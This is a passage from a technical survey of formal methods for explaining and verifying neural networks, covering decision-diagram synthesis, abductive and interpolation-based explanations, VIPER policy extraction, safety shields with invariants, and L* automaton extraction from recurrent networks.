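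They search for decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. The user supplies a list of tests and a maximum number of nodes. A weighted MaxSAT solver then chooses the diagram. Such a solver takes hard clauses, which it must satisfy, and soft clauses with weights, and it maximises the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. The encoding uses these true-or-false variables:

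- $\lambda_{i,p}$ is true if node $i$ uses test $p$. Hard clauses give each node exactly one test.
- $\tau_{i,c,j}$ is true if outcome $c$ at node $i$ leads to $j$, which is a later node or a leaf. Hard clauses give each outcome one destination. Since branches only lead forward, the diagram has no loops.
- $m_{i,s}$ is true if sample $s$, starting from node $i$, ends at a leaf with the label that the black box gave it. Hard clauses define this backwards from the leaves.
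- $u_i$ is true if some path from the first node reaches node $i$.

The soft clauses measure a diagram's accuracy and simplicity. For accuracy, each sample has a clause $m_{1,s}$ with weight 1. For simplicity, the clause "not $u_i$" is true when a node is unused. Other soft clauses favor tests that the user prefers. A diagram with the highest total weight of satisfied clauses is Pareto-optimal, because any diagram that was better on one score and no worse on the other would have a higher total.

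Once the algorithm has found one optimal diagram, any diagram with a different optimal pair of scores must be either more accurate and less simple than that one, or simpler and less accurate. The algorithm searches these two regions separately by adding hard limits on simplicity, and divides a region again whenever it finds another optimum there. Torfah and colleagues prove that this process ends with one diagram for every optimal pair of scores. The resulting list therefore includes a best diagram for any increasing function of accuracy and simplicity that a user might prefer.

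One of their case studies concerns a monitor that decides when an aircraft's camera is reliable enough to keep it on the runway's centreline. Among the optimal diagrams, one agrees with the monitor on 94% of samples and has a simplicity score of 0.71. Another agrees on 90% and scores 0.89 for simplicity. According to this simpler diagram, the camera is reliable if the aircraft starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, or within 2.5 metres in the morning.

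| Black box | Samples | Optimal diagrams | Median time per search | Longest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway monitor | 333 | 7 | 5.7 s | 389 s |
| Loan network, 5 layers of 200 ReLUs | 365 | 7 | 9.0 s | 388 s |
| Theorem-prover network, 3 layers of 200 ReLUs | 338 | 4 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |

The proof of optimality covers only the samples. To extend it to the black box, Torfah and colleagues use a result from learning theory. Let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of diagrams in the class. If one of them matches the black box exactly, then

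$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{E}|}{\delta}$$

samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the diagram with the best accuracy on the samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The sample sizes above come from this formula with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$.

The assumption of an exact match is doubtful, because the runway monitor is itself a decision tree with more than 800 nodes and the diagrams have at most seven. Without the assumption, the number of samples required rises from 333 to $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{E}|}{\delta}$, or about 13,900, and the MaxSAT formula grows in proportion. Testing the finished diagram separately would take less computation. A thousand fresh inputs would give its agreement rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence.

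The loan network shows how much an explanation depends on the tests the user supplies. In its synthetic training data, loans were mostly denied to people under 30, and to those aged 30 to 49 with incomes below $6,000. But the synthesiser could divide ages only at 35 and 60, so no diagram in the class could have expressed the training rule, even if the network had learned it perfectly.

Torfah and colleagues use a solver as the learner, to fit a diagram to a sample they fixed in advance. The method does not search for counterexamples, meaning inputs on which the diagram and the black box disagree.

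### Programs that match a sample exactly

In *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2023), Bjørner, Judson and colleagues looked for "mimic programs", which agree with a network on every input in a given sample. The solver cvc5 searches a grammar for an "if … then … else" program that fits all the examples.

The grammar for images can compare one pixel with another but not with a constant, so brightening the whole image evenly doesn't change the program's answer. For tables of data, where comparing age with blood pressure would make little sense, the grammar compares each feature with a short list of constants, such as its quartiles.

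The image experiment used a 34,000-parameter network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel digit images. Finding a program that matched the network on 100 images took an average of 19 seconds, and the programs used an average of 13 pixels. One program shown in full has 19 tests, nested up to six deep, and uses 23 pixels. Decision trees trained on the same examples used an average of 51 pixels. Part of that difference probably comes from the programs' grammar, since standard trees compare pixels only with constants.

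Programs built from 40 images agreed with the network on about 90% of other images. But the estimate for each sample size comes from ten runs with ten test images each, so a score of 90 out of 100 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 83% to 94%.

The other experiment used the Pima diabetes data, which has eight medical measurements for each of 768 people. The network had 722 parameters and was right about 78% of the time. Synthesis usually took less than a second, and the programs were about as large as ordinary decision trees. But their size grew in proportion to the number of examples, which suggests that, at least in these grammars, the programs were partly listing cases instead of expressing a compact rule.

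As Bjørner and colleagues acknowledge, a match on the sample proves nothing about any other input. Many synthesis solvers contain a counterexample loop, but here it could only draw counterexamples from the fixed list of examples, and it never queries the network about a new input. Bjørner and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal by Daniel Neider and Bishwamittra Ghosh that comes closer to CEGIS. It combines synthesis with statistical guarantees, so that the explanation has a high probability of making few errors.

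### Solver-backed reasons for single decisions

A solver can prove much more when the question concerns a single decision. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that, fixed at their current values, guarantee the network's output whatever values the others take. Formally, if $N(x) = c$, a set $X$ of features is sufficient when

$$\forall x' \in D:\; \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) \Rightarrow N(x') = c.$$

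The explanation must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. A different minimal explanation may still be smaller.

The standard deletion algorithm works as follows.

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, and ask a verifier whether the network can now output a different class.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again for good.
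4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn. The features that remain fixed are the explanation.

One pass over the features is enough, because a counterexample found with a few features free still exists when more are free. But each feature takes one solver call, so an MNIST image needs 784. The algorithm uses each counterexample only to show that a feature has to stay, and no learner uses it to build a better proposal.

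For the two-input network $N$, the explanation for each of the 64 decisions is "both inputs". Whatever the value of $a$, some values of $b$ are within 1 of it and others are at least 2 away, so neither input determines the output alone. This explanation gives little information about any particular decision, whereas the program gives the relation between the inputs.

Most methods let each feature move only a limited distance. Suppose the input is $(4,0)$ and each number can change by up to 2 within the domain. Changing only $a$ or only $b$ leaves the output at 1, but changing both can produce $(2,2)$, where the output is 0. Deletion therefore returns "$b$" if it frees $a$ first and "$a$" if it frees $b$ first. For $(7,0)$ it returns the empty set, because no permitted change alters the output.

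Verifier timeouts can make it unclear which features belong in an explanation. De Palma and colleagues give an example with a nine-input classifier. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on feature 7. The usual algorithm adds feature 7 to the explanation as though it mattered, and ends with 6, 7 and 9, where 9 is included because of another timeout. De Palma and colleagues instead label feature 7 "unknown" and let it vary in later queries. This enlarges the search region, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. Their explanation has four features instead of three, but it separates 6, 8 and 9, which have counterexamples, from 7, which the verifier couldn't resolve.

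Freeing several features at once would save calls, but testing each one separately first isn't enough, as $(4,0)$ shows. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to account for the features' combined effect. For each rival class, the bound is a starting value plus the most that each free feature could add to the rival's lead. If the total isn't positive for any rival, the whole batch can vary together. In the example, the network's total exceeds its threshold by 2.5, and moving either number can reduce it by at most 2. Either number can therefore vary safely on its own, but the bound doesn't guarantee that both can vary together. FAME greedily picks a large batch, recomputes the bounds, and repeats.

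Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with an earlier tool, VeriX+, on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time to compute one.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME with bounds only | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
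| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The largest speed-up is 25-fold, but on one network the explanations were larger. With bounds alone, FAME can also keep features that an exact solver would free, so the final column adds a run of VeriX+ to establish minimality. The networks are small, and the fully connected ones have only 20 ReLUs each. The guarantees cover changes of at most 0.05 per pixel on MNIST and 0.01 on GTSRB. When an explanation has more than a hundred pixels, the reader must still work out what they have in common.

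*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets the user focus on a dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The tool looks for the features most sensitive to that mistake and proves that small changes to them can't cause it.

### From features to regions

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) describes a region of inputs by a formula that can relate features to one another. A space explanation of a class is any formula that is true only of inputs the network puts in that class.

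Craig interpolation obtains the formula from a solver's proof. Take the input $(5,0)$, where $N$ outputs 1. A solver can prove that the statement "$a = 5$ and $b = 0$" contradicts the statement "$N$ outputs 0 on $(a,b)$". From the input, it derives $a-b \geq 5$. In the network, $u_1 \geq a-b$ and $u_2 \geq 0$, and an output of 0 requires $u_1 + u_2 \leq 1.5$, so $a-b \leq 1.5$. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and uses only the variables they share, here $a$ and $b$.

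One interpolant, $a-b \geq 5$, covers little beyond the original input. Another, $a-b > 1.5$, is the negation of what the solver derived from the network. It covers as much as possible on that side and is exactly half of the correct program for real-valued inputs. Starting from $(0,5)$ gives the other half, $b-a > 1.5$, and "or" joins the two halves.

This could be the basis of a counterexample loop in which a solver looks for an input in the class that no region covers yet, and the next region starts from that input. Labbaf and colleagues point out that users can merge explanations, but their experiments start from samples in a dataset.

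Interpolation needs only one solver call, however many features there are. On a heart-attack classifier with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units, it took 0.04 seconds per patient, compared with 0.08 seconds and 13 calls for an abductive explanation. The resulting formulas averaged 51 inequalities, which is too many to read easily. Removing unnecessary inequalities cut the average to between four and six for the most useful variants, but took 8 to 17 seconds. On an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, finding a formula took about 10 seconds, and most attempts to simplify the formulas timed out. Depth was a bigger obstacle than input size. In tests with one to four hidden layers, running time rose more steeply than that of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+.

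Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, address network depth by guiding the solver with the network's activations on the input they are explaining. For each ReLU, the solver first tries the state, active or inactive, that the ReLU has on that input. This changes the order of the search but not which answers are correct, and Kolárik and colleagues report that it made the solver faster by orders of magnitude.

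Kolárik and colleagues can also fix some units in their current state, which removes those case splits. To keep the explanation valid, they add the conditions under which the units stay in that state. For $N$ at $(5,0)$, these conditions don't shrink the region, because $a-b > 1.5$ already guarantees that the first unit is active and the second inactive. In a deeper network, they can shrink it. The method therefore finds a nearby input in another class and doesn't fix the units whose state differs between the two inputs. This made it possible to explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle, including classifiers with 3,072 inputs. The formulas are still as complex as those from 2025, so the researchers use separate tools to turn them into pictures that people can interpret.

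## How are trained controllers turned into programs that can be verified?

A controller observes the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, chooses an action, and repeats this many times. Engineers often train neural controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and training raises the probability of actions that earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. Researchers extract a program from the network by fitting a small program to its actions. They usually want a proof, for instance that the pendulum can never fall over, as well as an explanation, and a program with a few branches is easier to reason about over many steps than a network.

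### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

When a tree imitates a controller, its mistakes change the inputs it gets next, whereas a tree that imitates a loan classifier can get one application wrong without affecting the next. A tree that pushes a cart the wrong way ends up in a state that the network would have avoided. The network's own runs contain few examples of what to do in that state, so a tree trained on them is likely to make another mistake.

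If a tree picks the wrong action 1% of the time, independently at each step, it gets through 200 steps without a mistake in only about 13% of runs. When mistakes are rare but each one ruins the rest of the run, the expected loss grows with the square of the run's length, because doubling the length doubles both the number of opportunities for mistakes and the average number of steps each one ruins.

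DAGGER, an algorithm that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, deals with this by collecting examples from the student's runs instead of the teacher's. The student controls the system, the teacher provides the action it would have taken in every state the student reaches, and the student trains again on all the examples so far. After a few rounds, the examples cover the states that the student's mistakes lead to.

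### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapted DAGGER to decision trees. The resulting algorithm, VIPER, also accounts for how much a mistake in each state would reduce the total reward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the total reward from following the network from state $s$ onwards. VIPER works as follows.

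1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Label each state with the network's action, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, which is the most that one wrong action there could cost.
4. Draw a training set from the examples, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and fit a new tree to it.
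5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the tree that performs best in tests.

In cart-pole, a standard task, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. When the pole is upright and still, either push will do, so the state has a small weight. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push loses all future reward, so the weight is large.

A toy problem in the same paper shows why a high rate of agreement with the network isn't enough. The states form a line, with a reward slightly below $T$ at the right end and a reward of $T$ for taking the action "down" just before the left end. The network heads left and then goes down. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in all but one of the states it visits, but earns nothing because it never goes down. Always going right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

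Bastani and colleagues prove that weighting by cost gives a better worst-case guarantee than DAGGER's. The proof doesn't cover VIPER itself, because standard tree-learning algorithms don't meet its assumptions. In their experiments, though, VIPER's trees were much smaller, with 769 nodes needed to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for DAGGER. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared the two on the original Atari version of Pong. They suggest that their different kind of tree or their way of limiting its size may explain this, so the benefit of the weights is uncertain.

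| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What Bastani and colleagues proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | near each of five states, small changes don't alter the action |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 | after a repair, it never misses the ball |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
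| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | nothing |

VIPER resembles CEGIS in that the tree's mistakes lead to new examples, but these come from simulated runs, not from a solver searching for states where the tree and network disagree. Bastani and colleagues used an SMT solver, Z3, only on the finished trees, to check whether each tree was safe, not whether it matched the network.

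On toy Pong, Z3 found a counterexample to the safety of the extracted decision tree: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers fixed this by hand, adding one test at the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Extraction had introduced the flaw, so it gave no information about the original network.

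The cart-pole proof is weak because it covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, trained 21 VIPER trees for cart-pole and selected three that earned nearly the maximum reward. All three passed the ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. The researchers found actual failures in two of the trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a thousand test runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

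### Synthesising a program with a safety proof

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) made the proof part of the synthesis. The user supplies a sketch of the program. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the sketch is "return $\theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$", and the learner must find the constants $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

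The synthesizer chooses the program's constants by random search. It nudges them in a random direction and in the opposite one, simulates both resulting programs, and moves the constants towards the better one. A program scores well if its actions are close to the network's in the states the program itself reaches, and it incurs a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. For the pendulum, the search returned $-12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$. A person can see from this formula that the controller pushes the pendulum back harder the further it leans to one side ($\eta$) and the faster it is falling that way ($\omega$).

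The proof relies on an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and that the system can't leave. Zhu and colleagues describe this set by a polynomial $E$ that is zero or negative inside it. $E$ must satisfy three conditions:

- $E(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state $s$;
- $E(s) \leq 0$ for every starting state $s$;
- $E(s') \leq E(s)$ whenever the program takes the system from $s$ to $s'$ in one step.

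$E$ starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can never reach an unsafe state, where $E$ is positive. For example, let the state be a single number $x$, which an action $a$ changes to $x + a$. Runs start with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and $x$ is unsafe at 2 or above and at $-2$ or below. The program $a = -x/2$ halves $x$ at every step. The polynomial $E(x) = x^2 - 1$ is at most 0 in starting states and at least 3 in unsafe states. Each step divides $x^2$ by four, so $E$ never increases and the program never reaches an unsafe state.

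For real systems, a numerical solver searches for the coefficients of $E$. Often no single pair of program and invariant covers every starting state, so the counterexample loop is needed.

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet.
2. Fit a program to the network and look for an invariant that proves it safe from all the starting states.
3. If there is none, halve the region of starting states around the chosen one and try again.
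4. When a proof succeeds, store the program with its invariant.
5. Use Z3 to search for a starting state outside all the stored invariants. If it finds one, return to step 1 with that state. If it proves that none exists, stop.

The final program has the form "if the state is in the first invariant, use the first formula; otherwise, if it is in the second, use the second", and so on. For an oscillator with position $x$ and velocity $y$, the first formula was $0.39x - 1.41y$. Z3 found that this formula's invariant didn't cover the starting state $(2.249, 2)$, so the synthesis loop used that state to find a second formula, $0.88x - 2.34y$. Together the two invariants covered every starting state. On some problems the loop may run forever, because the regions can keep shrinking.

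In this loop, a counterexample is a starting state without a safety proof, whereas in the earlier sections it was an input on which the program and network disagree. The network only guides the search for a program, but that guidance can be essential. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's motor to weak pushes, they failed to train a safe linear program directly but quickly found one by imitating a network.

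Researchers now also use CEGIS to find the invariant itself. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes loops in which the learner trains a neural network to serve as $E$. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a verifier, such as an SMT solver, then either certifies this network or returns states where a condition fails. The trained network is part of the proof, and the loop isn't meant to explain the controller.

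### Using the program as a shield

Zhu and colleagues keep the network in control and use the program as a shield that overrides unsafe actions. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes the program's action, which is certain to keep the system inside the invariant.

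In the one-number example, suppose $x = 0.9$ and the network outputs $a = 0.3$. The next state would be 1.2, where $E = 0.44$, so the shield uses the program's action, $-0.45$, instead. The proof doesn't cover 1.2, even though that state isn't unsafe. The polynomial $x^2 - 2$ also meets all three conditions, and a shield based on it would have allowed the network's action. Larger invariants therefore lead to fewer interruptions, but they can require more complicated polynomials, which take longer to find and evaluate.

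The researchers tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The network alone had failures on eight of the tasks, but with the shield it had none on any task. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Task | State variables | Formulas in program | Synthesis time | Failed runs without shield | Interventions in 5 million steps | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
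| Satellite | 2 | 1 | 160 s | 0 | 0 | 3.4% |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 185 s | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 618 s | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

Even on the last task, the shield intervened in fewer than 2% of steps. A new shield also takes less time to produce than a new network. When the researchers made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, its existing network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. They synthesised a shield for the heavier pendulum in under ten minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25. However, the guarantee depends on the equations that describe the system, which include approximations. If the real pendulum behaves differently from those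 equations, the proof may not apply.

### Does the proof apply to the network?

Zhu and colleagues stress that proving the program safe doesn't prove the network safe, because the network may behave in ways the program doesn't capture. On cart-pole, the program alone took 1,913 steps on average to bring the system to rest, while the shielded network took 681, so the two control the cart differently. The program may give a rough idea of the network's strategy, but the proof doesn't establish that it does.

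If a checker proved that the program and network chose the same action in every state the system could reach, the safety proof would carry over. With a small error rate $\varepsilon$, much less carries over. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted trees from networks that steer a team of drones on a grid. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of test states. PRISM, a tool that computes the probabilities of events in a model, put the trees' risk of a collision at 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. For a run of $H$ steps, Farooq and Iqbal give the bound

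$$p_{\text{network}} \leq p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

With $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the right-hand side is about 4.2, so the bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a collision risk of at most 1%, the trees would have to agree with the networks on more than 99.996% of states. The researchers instead simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees in ordinary conditions, but it isn't a proof. PRISM's figure also relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave, so it isn't a guaranteed upper limit even for the trees.

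The alternative is to verify the network directly, using a verifier such as α,β-CROWN to check a trained policy before deployment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers this approach. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues found network verifiers ineffective for controllers that run indefinitely, but α,β-CROWN's results in the 2026 contest show that it can now handle small ones. For these controllers, a safety proof no longer requires an extracted program, and the remaining reason to extract one is that people can read it.

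### Keeping the program small enough to read

Kohler and colleagues object that VIPER's trees are often too large to interpret. A person can trace a single decision through a tree of 769 nodes but can't hold the whole policy in mind. The drone trees are even larger, with about 1,800 tests each, although Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to a dangerous decision.

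Kohler and colleagues limit the number of leaves and allow tests on the difference between two features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. One such test can replace many tests on single features, as with the diagonal band in the first section's example. With 64 nodes, their programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games but couldn't control two simulated walking robots. In a small study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated the Pong program easier to interpret than the output of three other methods, not including VIPER.

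The Pong program also revealed a possible flaw. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, but a controller that relies on the opponent does badly if the opponent stops moving. The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, and the program then worked in both situations. It is less clear whether the network also relied on the opponent. Because the two heights nearly always match, a tree could copy the network's actions using the opponent's height even if the network followed the ball. Testing the network in states where the heights differ would settle the question, and a checker searching for disagreements between the tree and the network would look for such states.

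However, imitation can work poorly when the tree's size is limited. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared VIPER with a solver that finds the best possible tree of a given size. In a game where the player crosses a slippery frozen lake while avoiding holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the solver's scored 0.68, where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. Both trees were limited to eight leaves, and VIPER had used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions in a part of the lake that its tree never reached.

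The solver maximises the tree's total reward directly instead of imitating a teacher. It treats the task as a mixed-integer linear program with a variable $x_{s,a}$ for how often the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. The total reward is a weighted sum of these variables. Constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the task's rules and set $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree chooses $a$ in $s$. Within two hours, the solver's trees did at least as well as VIPER's on 11 of 13 tasks, and on seven it proved that no better tree of that size exists. But the method needs a complete model of the task, and the largest task tested had only 2,424 states.

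Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained trees directly through trial and error in a simulator, which removed the need for a model. With at most 16 leaves, their trees had a higher average reward than VIPER's on 7 of 17 tasks and a lower one on the other 10. Their method did best where VIPER's teacher had learned a poor policy. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal performance on cart-pole, but a harder version, in which the pole starts out hanging down, needed at least 64.

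Trees trained this way can be useful controllers, but they don't explain a network because they weren't trained to imitate one. König and colleagues start from such trees and use a verifier's counterexamples to make them safer. The verifier tracks whole regions of states. It uses the tree's tests to split each region into pieces, each with a single action, and computes where each piece goes next. If a region reaches an unsafe state, the method traces it back several steps and starts half of the new training runs from there.

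To measure how much the counterexamples helped, the researchers also ran the loop with ordinary starting states instead. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples ended with a proof that the car always gets out within 200 steps, compared with 46 without them. On cart-pole, the average number of steps the verifier could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93 with counterexamples and to at least 85 without. But the average reward fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without, probably because the extra training stopped each run at step 200, while the reward covers up to 500 steps.

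## How is a finite automaton extracted from a recurrent network?

The controllers in the previous section chose each action from the system's current state. A recurrent network also carries a memory of what it has read, so a program that explains it has to keep track of that memory. That program is usually a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). For example, a DFA that recognises strings of 0s and 1s with no three 0s in a row needs four states: three for the number of consecutive 0s just read (none, one or two) and one for strings that have already broken the rule.

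In 1987, almost twenty years before Sketch, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that uses a counterexample loop to learn automata. Later researchers adapted it to trained networks.

### The L* algorithm

L* learns from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language, the set of strings that the automaton should accept. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly that language. If it doesn't, the teacher must return a string on which the proposal is wrong. When the teacher is a trained network, a membership query means running the network on the string, and an equivalence query means calling the checker.

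The learner can therefore pick informative strings between counterexamples, which makes the problem much easier. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed collection of labelled strings is NP-hard. L*, however, finds the smallest DFA for a language in time polynomial in the number of states in that DFA.

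The algorithm relies on the fact that two strings can share a state if adding any continuation to both puts either both or neither in the language. In the language of strings without three 0s in a row, for instance, 1 and 01 can share a state because the same continuations are allowed after each. The learner can't try every continuation, so it keeps a list of test suffixes and records the results in an observation table. Each row stands for a string, each column for a suffix, and the entry is 1 if the string followed by the suffix belongs to the language. The learner treats strings with identical rows as the same state.

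Before proposing an automaton, the learner makes sure that the table is closed and consistent, as *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) defines these terms. The table is closed if adding any symbol to a string that represents a state gives a row that some state already has. If no state has that row, the longer string becomes a new state. The table is consistent if strings with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to each. Otherwise the learner adds a suffix that separates them.

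For the language "no three 0s in a row", the learner starts with the empty string, written ε, as its only state and its only suffix. The strings ε, 0 and 1 all belong to the language, so their rows are identical and the learner proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every string. The teacher returns the counterexample 000. In one common version of L*, the learner then adds the counterexample's suffixes 0, 00 and 000 as columns.

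| String | ε | 0 | 00 | 000 | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 00 | ε |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 | ε |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 | 000 |

The rows for ε and 0 now differ, because 0 followed by 00 breaks the rule and ε followed by 00 doesn't. The string 0 therefore becomes a new state, and 00 and then 000 become states in the same way. Adding a 1 to ε, 0 or 00 gives a string with the same row as ε, so those transitions lead back to the start. A string that contains 000 breaks the rule whatever follows, so the last state leads only to itself. After 24 different membership queries and one counterexample, the learner proposes this four-state automaton, which is correct.

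Each counterexample adds at least one state to the proposed automaton, which never has more states than the smallest correct one. Learning a language that needs $n$ states therefore takes at most $n-1$ counterexamples.

### Using the network's states to find counterexamples

A recurrent network can take strings of any length as input, so the checker can't try them all. Researchers in the 1990s avoided this problem by building the automaton directly from the network's state vectors. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the idea to 1991, when Giles and colleagues grouped similar vectors into clusters and treated each cluster as a state. This method worked well on networks trained on small artificial languages. Casey gave a reason in 1996 by proving that any network that robustly learns a regular language (one that some DFA recognises) must organise its states to match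 the automaton.

If two strings put the network in exactly the same state vector, any continuation will produce the same outputs after both. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this fact to extract an automaton from a network that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. But vectors that play the same role are often close but not identical, and a method that fixes its clusters in advance can't detect when it has merged vectors that lead to different outputs.

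Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, combine clustering with L*. They divide the network's state space into regions, build an automaton from those regions, and compare it with the one L* proposes. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that comparing two automata takes only polynomial time.

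1. Start with the whole state space as one region.
2. Feed the network short strings before longer ones, recording which region each string reaches and which state it reaches in the proposal. Let the first vector found in a region represent the whole region.
3. If the network and the proposal disagree on one of these strings, return it as a counterexample.
4. If two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposal, find a suffix that the proposal accepts after one string and rejects after the other. Run the network on both extended strings.
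5. If the network disagrees with the proposal on either, return that string as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region is too coarse, so split it and start exploring again.
6. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept the proposal.

Suppose the proposed automaton is the four-state one above and the network's state space is still one region. The strings ε and 0 lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. The suffix 00 separates those states, because the automaton accepts 00 and rejects 000. If the network accepts both 00 and 000, then 000 is a counterexample. If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the automaton is right about both, and the method splits the region so that the network's state vectors after ε and after 0 fall on different sides.

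After the first split, Weiss and colleagues divide regions with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points with as wide a margin as possible. Each of these splits adds one region, however many numbers the network's state contains. The first split instead cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the vectors differ most, creating up to 1,024 regions, because a very coarse partition can match a very crude proposed automaton. For the same reason, the checker starts with one accepted string and one rejected string, which rule out any automaton that accepts every string or rejects every string.

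Every counterexample is real, because the method checks it against the network. The network's outputs also justify every state of the extracted automaton, so a large automaton is a sign that the network's behaviour is complicated. Acceptance is a much weaker result, because it means only that the proposal agrees with the second automaton, which is an approximation that uses one vector to represent each region. Weiss and colleagues state that this doesn't prove the proposal equivalent to the network.

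### How well it works

Researchers often test extraction on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages that include "no three 0s in a row". Weiss and colleagues trained a network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common recurrent design, on each language. Their method extracted the correct automaton from all seven networks, in under two seconds each.

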